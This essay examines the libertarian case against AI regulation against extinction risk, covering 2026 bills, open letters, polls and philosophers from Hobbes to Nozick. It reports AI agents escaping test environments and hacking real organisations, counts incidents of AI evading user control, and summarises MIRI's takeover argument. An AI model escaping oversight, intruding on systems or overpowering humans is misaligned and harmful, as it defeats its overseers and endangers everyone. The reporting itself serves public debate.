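# The Libertarian Case Against AI Regulation and the Choice Between Liberty and Survival

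## What is the libertarian argument, and what do its terms mean?

The libertarian case against AI regulation holds that governments should leave people free to build, sell and use artificial intelligence, and should step in only when someone uses it to commit an ordinary wrong such as theft, assault or fraud. Its best-known American advocates write for the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, two think tanks that favour free markets, and for the magazine Reason. Libertarian writers made much the same argument about the internet and self-driving cars. AI is a harder case because a number of researchers, including some who build the leading systems, believe that future AI could kill every human being. If they are right, people might have to give up some liberty to survive.

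### The argument

Libertarianism is a family of views on which coercion, above all by the state, needs a very strong justification, and people may otherwise do as they choose with themselves and their property. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* sets it out, the state may force people to refrain from infringing the liberty of others, but it may not force them to serve other people's good, or even their own. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

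1. Regulation coerces developers and users. It makes them, under threat of punishment, do things they would not otherwise do, or give up things they would.
2. Coercion for the sake of safety needs a justification, and the mere fact that it would make people safer does not supply one.
3. So the state should leave AI free, apart from the ordinary law against force and fraud.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), point to its prison terms of up to 20 years, its open-ended pause on AI development, and its new cabinet-level department to oversee the technology. Supporters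 of such laws can grant that this is force. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay in favour of legislation, does so openly, and adds that legal force is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". This distinguishes it from mob violence, since anyone who knows the rule can avoid the penalty, but a developer who obeys to stay out of prison is still coerced by the threat.

Libertarians disagree with most other people about the second premise. If safety were reason enough for a ban, the state could forbid mountaineering, motorcycles and unpasteurised cheese. Libertarians think the state has no right to do so, because people are entitled to risk their own lives.

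Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if building a powerful AI system does not already infringe anyone's liberty. The argument's defenders seldom state this assumption. It is easy to grant for a program that drafts letters, but it is the point in dispute for a system that might kill bystanders. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who brought libertarianism into academic debate in 1974, found it hard to say when a mere risk to others violates their rights.

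The conclusion comes in stronger and weaker versions. Thierer's version is "permissionless innovation", which R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes as a default under which experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted laws deal with particular abuses. Dean Ball, a policy writer, expects in *Before Leviathan Wakes* that existing law and private problem-solving will settle "most mundane AI governance challenges". Londono (2026), writing for Cato in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, is more open to regulation and welcomes "light-touch" rules that address core concerns. Because Thierer's default has an exception built into it and Ball's confidence extends only to mundane problems, neither position by itself settles what to do about a threat of extinction.

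### Two kinds of libertarian

A rights-based libertarian opposes coercion, whatever its results, because it violates people's rights. A consequentialist libertarian opposes most government intervention because it tends to do more harm than good. The two usually vote the same way, so the difference is easy to miss.

Suppose a government proposes requiring a licence to train a large AI model. A rights-based libertarian would object that peaceful people should not need permission to do peaceful work, even if licensing prevented some accidents. The objection rests on self-ownership, the idea that each person has the same kind of control over their own body and labour that owners have over their possessions. Such rights are side constraints, meaning moral limits on how people may be treated that good results do not override.

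The consequentialist judges the licence by its effects. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that applies economics to law, gives a representative version of the reasoning. It holds that a regulation should correct a demonstrated market failure, take a form that suits that failure, and have benefits that exceed its costs. Many proposals fail such a test, and a cautious rule can even make people less safe, as *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation* argues in general terms. For instance, if self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, a rule that delays them leads to more deaths. But the consequentialist would accept a licence that passed the test. This opposition to AI regulation therefore depends on facts about AI and about governments, and new facts could overturn it.

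### Liberty and harm

Libertarians usually understand liberty as negative liberty, or freedom from interference by others. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, takes this definition from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who in 1958 measured such freedom by the degree to which "no man or body of men interferes with my activity". A programmer has the negative liberty to publish a model if nobody stops her, even if she lacks the money to train one.

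A rival conception of liberty is non-domination, which means freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit did most to revive this idea. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, who still lives at the master's mercy. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the US Congress, shows why the distinction matters for AI. According to Tosin Akintola in Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026), the bill would let the secretary of homeland security slow or shut down AI systems that the government deems powerful. Developers would keep much of their negative liberty until the secretary acted, but if nothing checks the secretary's judgment, they would lose non-domination as soon as the law took effect. In *We're Setting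 Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) raises a similar worry about powers the government already holds, which he says face few clear limits.

Non-domination can also count against leaving AI unregulated. A company that alone controlled a superintelligence would have power over everyone, and its good behavior would be no more of a safeguard than the kindly master's. Libertarians who care about unchecked power have to watch both the state and the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

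Under the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill stated in *On Liberty* (1859), society may use power over someone against their will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not a sufficient reason. So the state may not stop an adult from drinking himself into illness, but may stop him from driving drunk. Mill saw that the state's power to prevent harm is harder to limit than its power to punish it. In the case of poison, he thought the state could rightly ban it if people used it only for murder, but because it has innocent uses, he preferred labels and a register of buyers. The principle therefore permits some regulation of dangerous products but does not settle how much. Nearly all the serious argument about AI is about that question, because the harm that worries people most would fall on others.

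### Where survival enters

The libertarian argument developed around risks that people take for themselves, as climbers do, and risks that fall on bystanders but do not destroy society. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, groups AI with these risks, writing that of course it is risky, and "so are electricity, aviation, pharmaceuticals, and teenagers with driver's licenses". After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause, courts award damages to the families, and airlines change their procedures. Freedom to experiment is tolerable partly because other people survive the failed experiments and learn from them.

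Extinction fits neither pattern. Most of the people it would kill have not agreed to the risk, and nobody would be left to sue or study what went wrong. This is a problem even on strictly libertarian terms. Among the rights that make up self-ownership, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a right to compensation and a right of prior restraint against someone who is about to violate one's rights. Compensation is worthless after extinction, so only prior restraint could protect anyone, and stopping a dangerous act before it happens looks much like regulation. A libertarian can answer that "about to" covers an imminent attack, such as a raised fist, but not a research programme with an uncertain outcome. *Who is advocating for regulations?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, discusses libertarians who generally distrust government but favour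 certain kinds of AI rules.

All this applies only to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large but survivable harm. It would be a catastrophe if criminals used AI to shut down a whole country's hospitals and power grid. Thousands might die, but the survivors could rebuild, prosecute the criminals and write better software. A superintelligence that killed everyone would be an existential disaster, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, even if no one died in it. The usual remedies for catastrophes, such as liability, insurance and backup systems, depend on there being survivors, so even if they are good enough for attacks on hospitals, it doesn't follow that they are good enough for the risk of extinction.

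### The danger, and the state of AI

The fullest case for expecting AI to kill everyone comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* first claims that AI progress will not stop at human level. Its example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human in three days. MIRI says a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards a result whatever gets in its way, and any system able to carry out long and difficult projects must do this. Developers cannot reliably choose that goal, because they do not write a modern AI line by line. They train it by rewarding outward behaviour, and a system can behave well in training for reasons other than the intended ones. Even without malice, a system with nearly any goal would find humans an obstacle, since they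 might switch it off or build a competitor, and they live on land and energy that it could use. Developers could not correct their mistake and try again, because a vastly more capable system would win the conflict.

People who share this worry disagree with parts of the account. In the LessWrong comments on *The Problem*, one critic argues that AI systems roughly as good as humans may exist for some years before vastly superhuman ones arrive, and that a three-year gap would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender compares the situation to a city raising a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, what its keepers learned while it was small must still work the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. The critic accepts that no plan removes all risk from that step, but denies that failure is likely. The dispute is over how large the danger is, and estimates range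 from close to zero to MIRI's figure of more than 90 percent.

As of December 2026, nobody has announced a superintelligence. The leading public models write software, prove new mathematical theorems and work as agents, carrying out tasks of many steps with little supervision. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, described it as possibly powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI is a loose term for AI that can do roughly whatever a person can do. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* reserves "superintelligence" for AI well beyond that level, which can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including science and war. The bill in Congress sets a lower bar. According to Sanders and Casar's summary,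 *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If Brockman is right about Astra, a ban with this definition might reach a product already on sale. Someone could therefore accept MIRI's whole argument and still think the bill's definition coerces too many people.

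### Four ways to answer

Opponents of regulation have four ways to answer the survival objection. They often use several at once, though each needs different support.

1. Liberty has priority anyway. On this view the state may not coerce innocent people even to save everyone, or a free people may prefer the risk of death to life under the necessary controls. The answer needs no facts about AI. It is open to rights-based libertarians, but hardly to consequentialists, who can't leave extinction out of the accounts.

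2. The danger is too improbable. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, gives the short version in her title. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), doubts individual steps of the case, such as whether AI that improves itself would really run out of control and whether intelligence alone could overcome human will and economic constraints. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who do not argue as libertarians, reach a similar place in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic intervention, and the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

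3. Regulation would not help. Officials may know too little and move too slowly; the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* denies that either Washington or the states have the knowledge, incentives or capacity for the job. Foreign governments might also carry on in secret. Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, wants international limits on AI, and even he concedes, as Reason reports, that it would be hard to verify that neither the United States nor China was hiding untested models.

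4. Regulation is the greater danger. Schlott (2026), in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, distrusts the sudden popular passion for the cause. Petti expects that a ban would require "tyrannical means" and would leave the technology with an unaccountable monopoly. In its most serious form the fear is of lock-in, a political order that has become practically impossible to change. This turns the survival objection around: if irreversible losses deserve special weight, the permanent loss of freedom deserves it too.

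## How have supporters and opponents of AI regulation used the choice between safety and liberty?

Since at least 2023, people on both sides of the AI debate have used the choice between safety and liberty to make three different claims. The first is that liberty must not be traded for safety, in the spirit of Benjamin Franklin's 1755 remark about people who would give up "essential Liberty" for "a little temporary Safety". The second is that safety must come first, since the dead have no liberties. The third, that the choice is false, has the most mixed following. Some advocates of regulation think good rules would restrict freedom very little, and some libertarians think freedom to build is safer.

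### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". They took a strict safety-first position, in which nobody should develop powerful systems until people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable.

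Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought a pause was far too weak. In an essay for Time that month, he called for shutting down AI development altogether and said governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if anyone broke the moratorium.

The reply in Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* hardly mentions liberty and argues mainly from failed predictions of catastrophe. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, and in 2002 a petroleum geologist thought that dwindling oil might lead to extinction. The article argues that demanding confidence before anyone builds would require nearly perfect foresight, whereas new technologies have always developed by trial and error. It ends by endorsing the economist Robin Hanson's view that "now is not the time to regulate A.I.", because nobody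 yet knows how future systems will fail. The article also offered the reassurance that GPT-4 could reason only when someone prompted it. That is now much less reassuring, because by the autumn of 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

Two months after the pause letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which Time printed in full. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not have to say how much liberty they would give up, because the statement named no law.

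### SB 1047 and the right to compute

In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. They could have been sued if they neglected these duties and disaster followed. The bill addressed harms that, in words quoted by New Humanist, would come "from AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which invited the objection Hanson had raised the year before.

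Wiener argued that California could have both safety and innovation, as the bill's title implied. OpenAI replied that the bill would slow innovation and that such rules belonged to the federal government. Four in five Americans supported the bill, according to New Humanist, but lobbying by OpenAI and industry groups helped to defeat it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, citing safety. He said that a law aimed only at the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm.

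Most of this dispute was about innovation, which is different from liberty. Government subsidies can speed up invention, but libertarians oppose them, and a law against fraud may slow some inventors down without violating anyone's rights.

Supporters of a "right to compute" brought the argument back to liberty. In 2025, Montana passed the first law of this kind, the Montana Right to Compute Act. It treats the lawful use of computers as part of the fundamental rights to property and free expression, and it allows the government to restrict that use only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. American courts apply almost the same test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few of those laws survive it. The Act shifts the burden of proof from developers to the state, which must show that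 no milder rule would work.

The Montana act still leaves room for regulation, and itself requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to write a risk management policy. It protects Montanans only from state and local authorities, because it cannot bind Congress. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed a similar right for their state constitution.

### Peter Thiel and the fear of world government

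The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, has made the most sweeping version of the argument that liberty must not be given up for safety. In 2024 a group of researchers from universities, civil society and industry proposed an international system to monitor the computing power that developers use to train advanced models. New Humanist reports that Thiel derided this as a blueprint for totalitarianism that could end with the monitoring of every keystroke on every computer. The worry is that, because computers are everywhere, a regulator who must be certain that nobody is building a forbidden system may end up watching everybody.

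Thiel also uses religious terms to argue that people could lose their liberty to someone who offers them survival. In a 2024 interview at Stanford's Hoover Institution, he described the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, as a figure who "pretends to be greater than Christ", according to The New World. He complained that the classic novels about the Antichrist never explain convincingly how such a person could take over the world. In June 2025 he told the New York Times that the Antichrist would do so by talking endlessly about Armageddon and existential risk and promising regulation as the rescue.

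The researchers Thiel attacked had already conceded part of his case, warning in their report that controls on computing power could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They proposed the controls anyway, so they are among the advocates who accept some loss of liberty. The essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* also accepts such a loss and openly defends legal force.

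In its winter 2025 issue, New Humanist takes neither side. Its stated goal is "no catastrophe, no tyranny", and it would allow strong rules on AI if courts could review them and they expired unless legislators renewed them. It faults the European Union's AI Act for having only periodic reviews and no expiry date.

Haydn Belfield, who studied existential risk at Cambridge, attacked Thiel's libertarianism in *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world*, a response to a different speech, which Thiel gave at the Oxford Union in 2023. In that speech, Thiel blamed slow technological progress on scientists who had come to fear their own inventions. Belfield replied that it is a fantasy to think people can reduce existential risk, or live through it, "just with individual action, the invisible hand of the market" and a wish to go faster. His example of individual action is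 the estate that Thiel bought in New Zealand as a refuge in case society collapsed. Belfield would speed up protective technologies such as vaccines, but he also wants treaties, stricter rules for biological laboratories and safety tests for high-risk AI. He does not discuss whether the governments that enforce these measures might become tyrannical, so Thiel could agree that markets alone will not prevent extinction and still be just as afraid of tyranny.

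By the end of 2025, those who put safety first wanted more than a pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and more than 50,000 people signed. According to the text in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the prohibition should stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work is safe and "strong public buy-in". The second condition gives the public a say, which the 2023 letter did not. A rights-based libertarian would not be satisfied, because on that view a majority cannot consent on behalf of the person being coerced.

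### The summer and autumn of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 had signed it within a week, among them Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories feared that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country would dare to slow down alone. They asked the US government to help develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to slow development, so that the option would exist, but they did not ask for a pause.

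Some supporters of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter presented its proposal as a way to protect freedom. One signatory, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, wrote that a US-backed effort was vital for "the liberties of the free world". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if governments did not lay the groundwork early, they would either fail to coordinate or "have to do so via much worse mechanisms". Representative Josh Gottheimer went beyond the letter, calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). He cited the models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations. The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New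 York State Assembly, 2026).

The subject reached a mass audience on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon was accusing the companies of risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm without their consent. This charge is more awkward for libertarians than a plea for caution, because they also object when one person risks another's life. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company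 had no plan yet. Senator Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and promised the bill to ban superintelligence.

Amodei then published an essay that weekend calling for a coordinated slowdown and for independent evaluators inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it. Tosin Akintola answered in Reason that executives who want to slow down are free to do so on their own. This would be the libertarian solution, because a company that restrains itself coerces nobody. But the employees had already pointed out in their letter that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Akintola also warned that lawmakers would go further than the executives wished and "usurp their ownership and authority".

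Other writers for Reason and the Cato Institute replied over the next two months, and few of them argued that liberty outranks survival. Cato's Jennifer Huddleston treated the choice as false, writing on September 14 that people had "found better solutions" which limit the risks while letting the technology progress. Steven Greenhut doubted that the government could deliver safety at all. In Reason's *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* (2026), he notes that officials struggle to modernise the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and concludes that "there's no way they can impose meaningful controls" on systems that puzzle their own makers. He still takes the risk seriously, citing a British research group's count of 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which AI systems slipped out of their users' control. In November Rikki Schlott, also at Cato, appealed to the record of earlier inventions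 in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), calling history "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented.

Opponents of AI regulation were angry enough that Robby Soave tried to calm his allies. The title of his Reason article, *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026), presents the fear as mistaken but sincere, and he asks them to avoid "paranoia and bad faith". Lind's UnHerd article, *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), compares fear of AI extinction to the panic over Covid, which recalls the emergency restrictions of 2020.

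Some people who favour regulation also want less talk of extinction. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, points to harms AI has already caused. He writes that the US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. He believes there are proven ways to regulate disruptive technology, and that "apocalyptic fantasies can be a useful distraction" for those who oppose such regulation.

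### What the public said

On September 24 Reason reported a poll in which 48 percent of American adults wanted to pause AI. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. According to *Half the public wants to pause AI* (Ibrahim, 2026), respondents could either agree that "AI is now good enough" and support a pause in its advancement to reduce risks, or prefer to continue developing more advanced AI. Support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, and it exceeded support for continuing in every country.

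In the same poll, 78 percent of Americans saw some risk that advanced AI could "destroy humanity". Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could give that answer, so this does not show that they thought it likely. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey that did ask about likelihood. In the early summer of 2026, before Coxon resigned, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, and only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

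Hendrix compares five other national polls from 2026:

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace |
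| Quinnipiac University, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

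The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart, yet 55 percent wanted to stop or slow down AI in the CBS poll and 77 percent in the Quinnipiac poll. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac offered a delay that would end once someone had evaluated the systems, which is easier to accept than one with no stated purpose. In the four polls that gave figures by party, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but in three of them most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast.

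None of the five questions mentions liberty. They measure whether people want AI to slow down, which a person can want without wanting the government to compel it. Two other surveys asked about regulation directly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March 2026 that 65 percent of 1,330 adult citizens, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In August, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of the risks, while 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. That question still contrasted safety with innovation rather than liberty. A libertarian might get a different result by asking about prison terms for programmers or inspections of private computers.

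### China as a third value

The rivalry with China adds national power to the debate over safety and liberty, and politicians and companies have mostly used it to argue against regulation. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and described how authoritarian governments had used AI for surveillance and propaganda. A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", although he added that "we can put guardrails".

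Libertarians turn this into an argument about freedom. In Reason's *AI could make our lives better* (2026), Adam Thierer tells the broadcaster John Stossel that China's values will come "baked into their systems: censorship, surveillance, and control". Stossel agrees with Trump about the race and concludes, "We want technologies of freedom to win." The argument now concerns the liberty of billions of people who might one day get their information from Chinese AI, as well as that of American developers who want to be left alone.

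The law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should give up safety rules in order to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that this sacrifice does not serve national security, the goal used to justify it. Abiri says a lead gained by speed does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules often help companies, because uncertainty about liability deters investors more than regulation does. In his view, dropping the rules makes everyone less secure, as it spreads the means to build biological weapons and, in the long run, leads rival states to deploy systems they cannot control. Abiri therefore supports regulation but denies that it requires a trade-off, and he looks for rules that "enhance both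 safety and progress". However, his first point can be used against him, because if new abilities reach China within months, American rules alone will not keep dangerous systems out of the world for long.

The American public cares less than its president does about winning the AI race. In the Politico poll, 43 percent said the country should be willing to fall behind others in AI, and 37 percent said it should not.

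People also cite China as a reason for more control, especially over open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a version of its open-weight model Kimi that could compete with the best American systems, and the Trump administration considered banning American companies from running Chinese models. Amodei denied that he was behind the idea. As Willison reports, he wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", while warning that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States. But he called for mandatory safety testing before any company releases a model, and he thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed ones because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". In his September essay he wanted to deny China advanced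 chips but also to reach an agreement with it on testing.

Jensen Huang, a founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, arguing that American leadership depends on "a strong, open ecosystem". In a November article for Reason, Matthew Petti defends open models and accuses China hawks and AI safety activists of joining forces to "stamp out the freedom to choose". He compares their campaign to the US government's attempt in the early 1990s to classify encryption as a military technology and stop Americans from exporting it over the internet.

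## Does liberty have priority over survival?

Some opponents of AI regulation could accept that AI might kill everyone and that regulation might prevent it, but still hold that liberty comes first. The usual reply, the precondition argument, is that people must be alive to be free. Anyone who values liberty must therefore value survival too, at least as a means to liberty.

The question goes back to the seventeenth century. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined the right of nature as each person's liberty to use their own power to stay alive. He thought people without a government should give up nearly all of that liberty to a sovereign in return for safety. But he held that they could not give up the right to resist someone who came to kill them, because they had made the bargain in order to stay alive.

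John Locke is closer to modern libertarians, who take from him the idea that people own themselves. Yet in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) he denied that people may destroy themselves, and held that each person, when their own life is not at stake, should "preserve the rest of mankind". He thought officials could pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. But he also called freedom "the fence" to self-preservation, because anyone with absolute power over another person could kill them at will. He concluded that people should treat anyone who seeks such power over them as a threat to their lives. Locke therefore saw the fear of death as a reason to resist power as well as to submit to it, whereas Hobbes saw it mainly as a reason to submit.

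The precondition argument shows that survival matters to liberty, but it doesn't show how much liberty a given increase in the chance of survival is worth. Eating is a precondition of playing the violin, but that doesn't mean a violinist should spend every spare hour eating. If any increase in the chance of survival outweighed any loss of liberty, a government would be justified in confiscating all private computers to lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion.

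### Counting only liberty

Suppose someone cares only about liberty and gives extinction a score of zero. They score each policy by multiplying the liberty survivors would have by the chance that people survive.

| Policy | Liberty if people survive | Chance of survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100% | 90% | 0.90 |
| First rule | 95% | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Second rule | 90% | 95% | 0.855 |

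The first rule narrowly passes, but the second fails even though it saves just as many lives. So even someone who gives no weight to life for its own sake should accept some restrictions and reject others.

In general, a rule that raises the chance of survival from *s* to *t* passes if the share of liberty it takes is less than 1 − *s*/*t*. In the example, that limit is a little over 5 percent. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, and thinks a rule would halve it, should give up at most about half a percent of their liberty for it. Someone who agrees with MIRI that the risk exceeds 90 percent could accept a rule that took up to 80 percent of everyone's liberty, if it raised the chance of survival from 10 to 50 percent. These two people disagree mostly about the danger, and they may value liberty equally.

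Nobody can really measure liberty in percentages, and the calculation also leaves out time. If a pause took away a tenth of people's liberty for ten years, the overall loss would be very small if humanity then lived freely for a thousand years, but a full tenth if the restriction were never lifted. A libertarian who believes that governments rarely give up emergency powers should therefore use a figure close to the full tenth.

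### Rawls and the priority of liberty

Some philosophers think liberty should not go into such a sum at all. John Rawls gave it a formal priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Taylor quotes his rule in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* as "the basic liberties can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". Rawls put his principles in lexical order, like words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Under this rule, no amount of extra wealth can make up for the loss of a basic liberty.

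Rawls's priority of liberty helps opponents of AI regulation less than it may seem to, because his list of basic liberties is short. It includes freedom of speech, conscience and thought, the right to hold personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. It leaves out freedom of contract and the right to own the means of production, which include data centres. Requiring a licence to train very large models would therefore probably not affect a basic liberty. The monitoring of every keystroke that Peter Thiel fears certainly would, and a ban on publishing research might.

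Rawls's rule also has an exception. John Davenport of Fordham University explains that a government may limit a liberty for the sake of liberty itself, for example to preserve the conditions on which liberties depend. This is the precondition argument again, within a theory that puts liberty first. Rawls applied the exception to conscription, which takes away a young man's freedom and may get him killed, and which he allowed only for the defence of liberty. If a government may draft people to stop an invader who would end their freedom, it is hard to see why it could never stop a company from building something that would end everyone's freedom.

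Rawls gave liberty priority only under reasonably favourable conditions, where a society's institutions and level of development allow people to exercise the basic liberties if they have the political will. The priority may lapse during a famine or after the state has collapsed. This proviso is a poor fit for emergency controls on AI, because Americans in 2026 can plainly exercise their basic liberties, and a future danger doesn't change that. Advocates of such controls would do better to argue that the controls protect liberty.

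The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Rawls had not properly explained why liberty should come first, and Rawls agreed. Rawls later argued that people need the basic liberties to develop and use a sense of justice and to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Only living people can do either, so his argument gives no reason to prefer extinction to a restriction on liberty.

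Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that any lexical ranking has trouble with risk. One example is the rule that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever good it would do. If courts may take no chance of this, they can never convict anyone. If the rule applies only when a judge is certain that a defendant is innocent, it will almost never apply. The cut-off could instead be somewhere in between, say at a 5 percent chance of innocence. The rule would then permit convicting each of two defendants who have a 4 percent chance of being innocent, but forbid the two convictions taken together, because the chance that at least one defendant is innocent is nearly 8 percent.

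Absolute priority for survival has the same defect. Almost any use of a computer has some minute chance of contributing to extinction, so the state could forbid them all. Absolute priority for liberty would rule out even a law against murder, because enforcing it will sometimes lead to the punishment of an innocent person. Huemer, himself a libertarian, recommends giving every reason a finite weight and multiplying it by the probability that it applies. Rights can still weigh a great deal on this view. This approach supports the kind of calculation in the table, though people could also count things other than liberty.

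### Nozick and the catastrophe he left open

Nozick rejected sums of this kind even when they count only rights, an approach he called "utilitarianism of rights". He thought that if the state may violate one person's rights whenever this leads to fewer violations overall, it treats rights as one more quantity to maximise. He understood rights instead as side constraints. In a passage that Sanchez (2006) quotes in *When Is a Side Constraint Not a Side Constraint?*, Nozick gives as his reason that society is not a big person who makes a sacrifice now for its own later good. It consists only of separate people, and someone who uses one of them to benefit the rest is just using that person.

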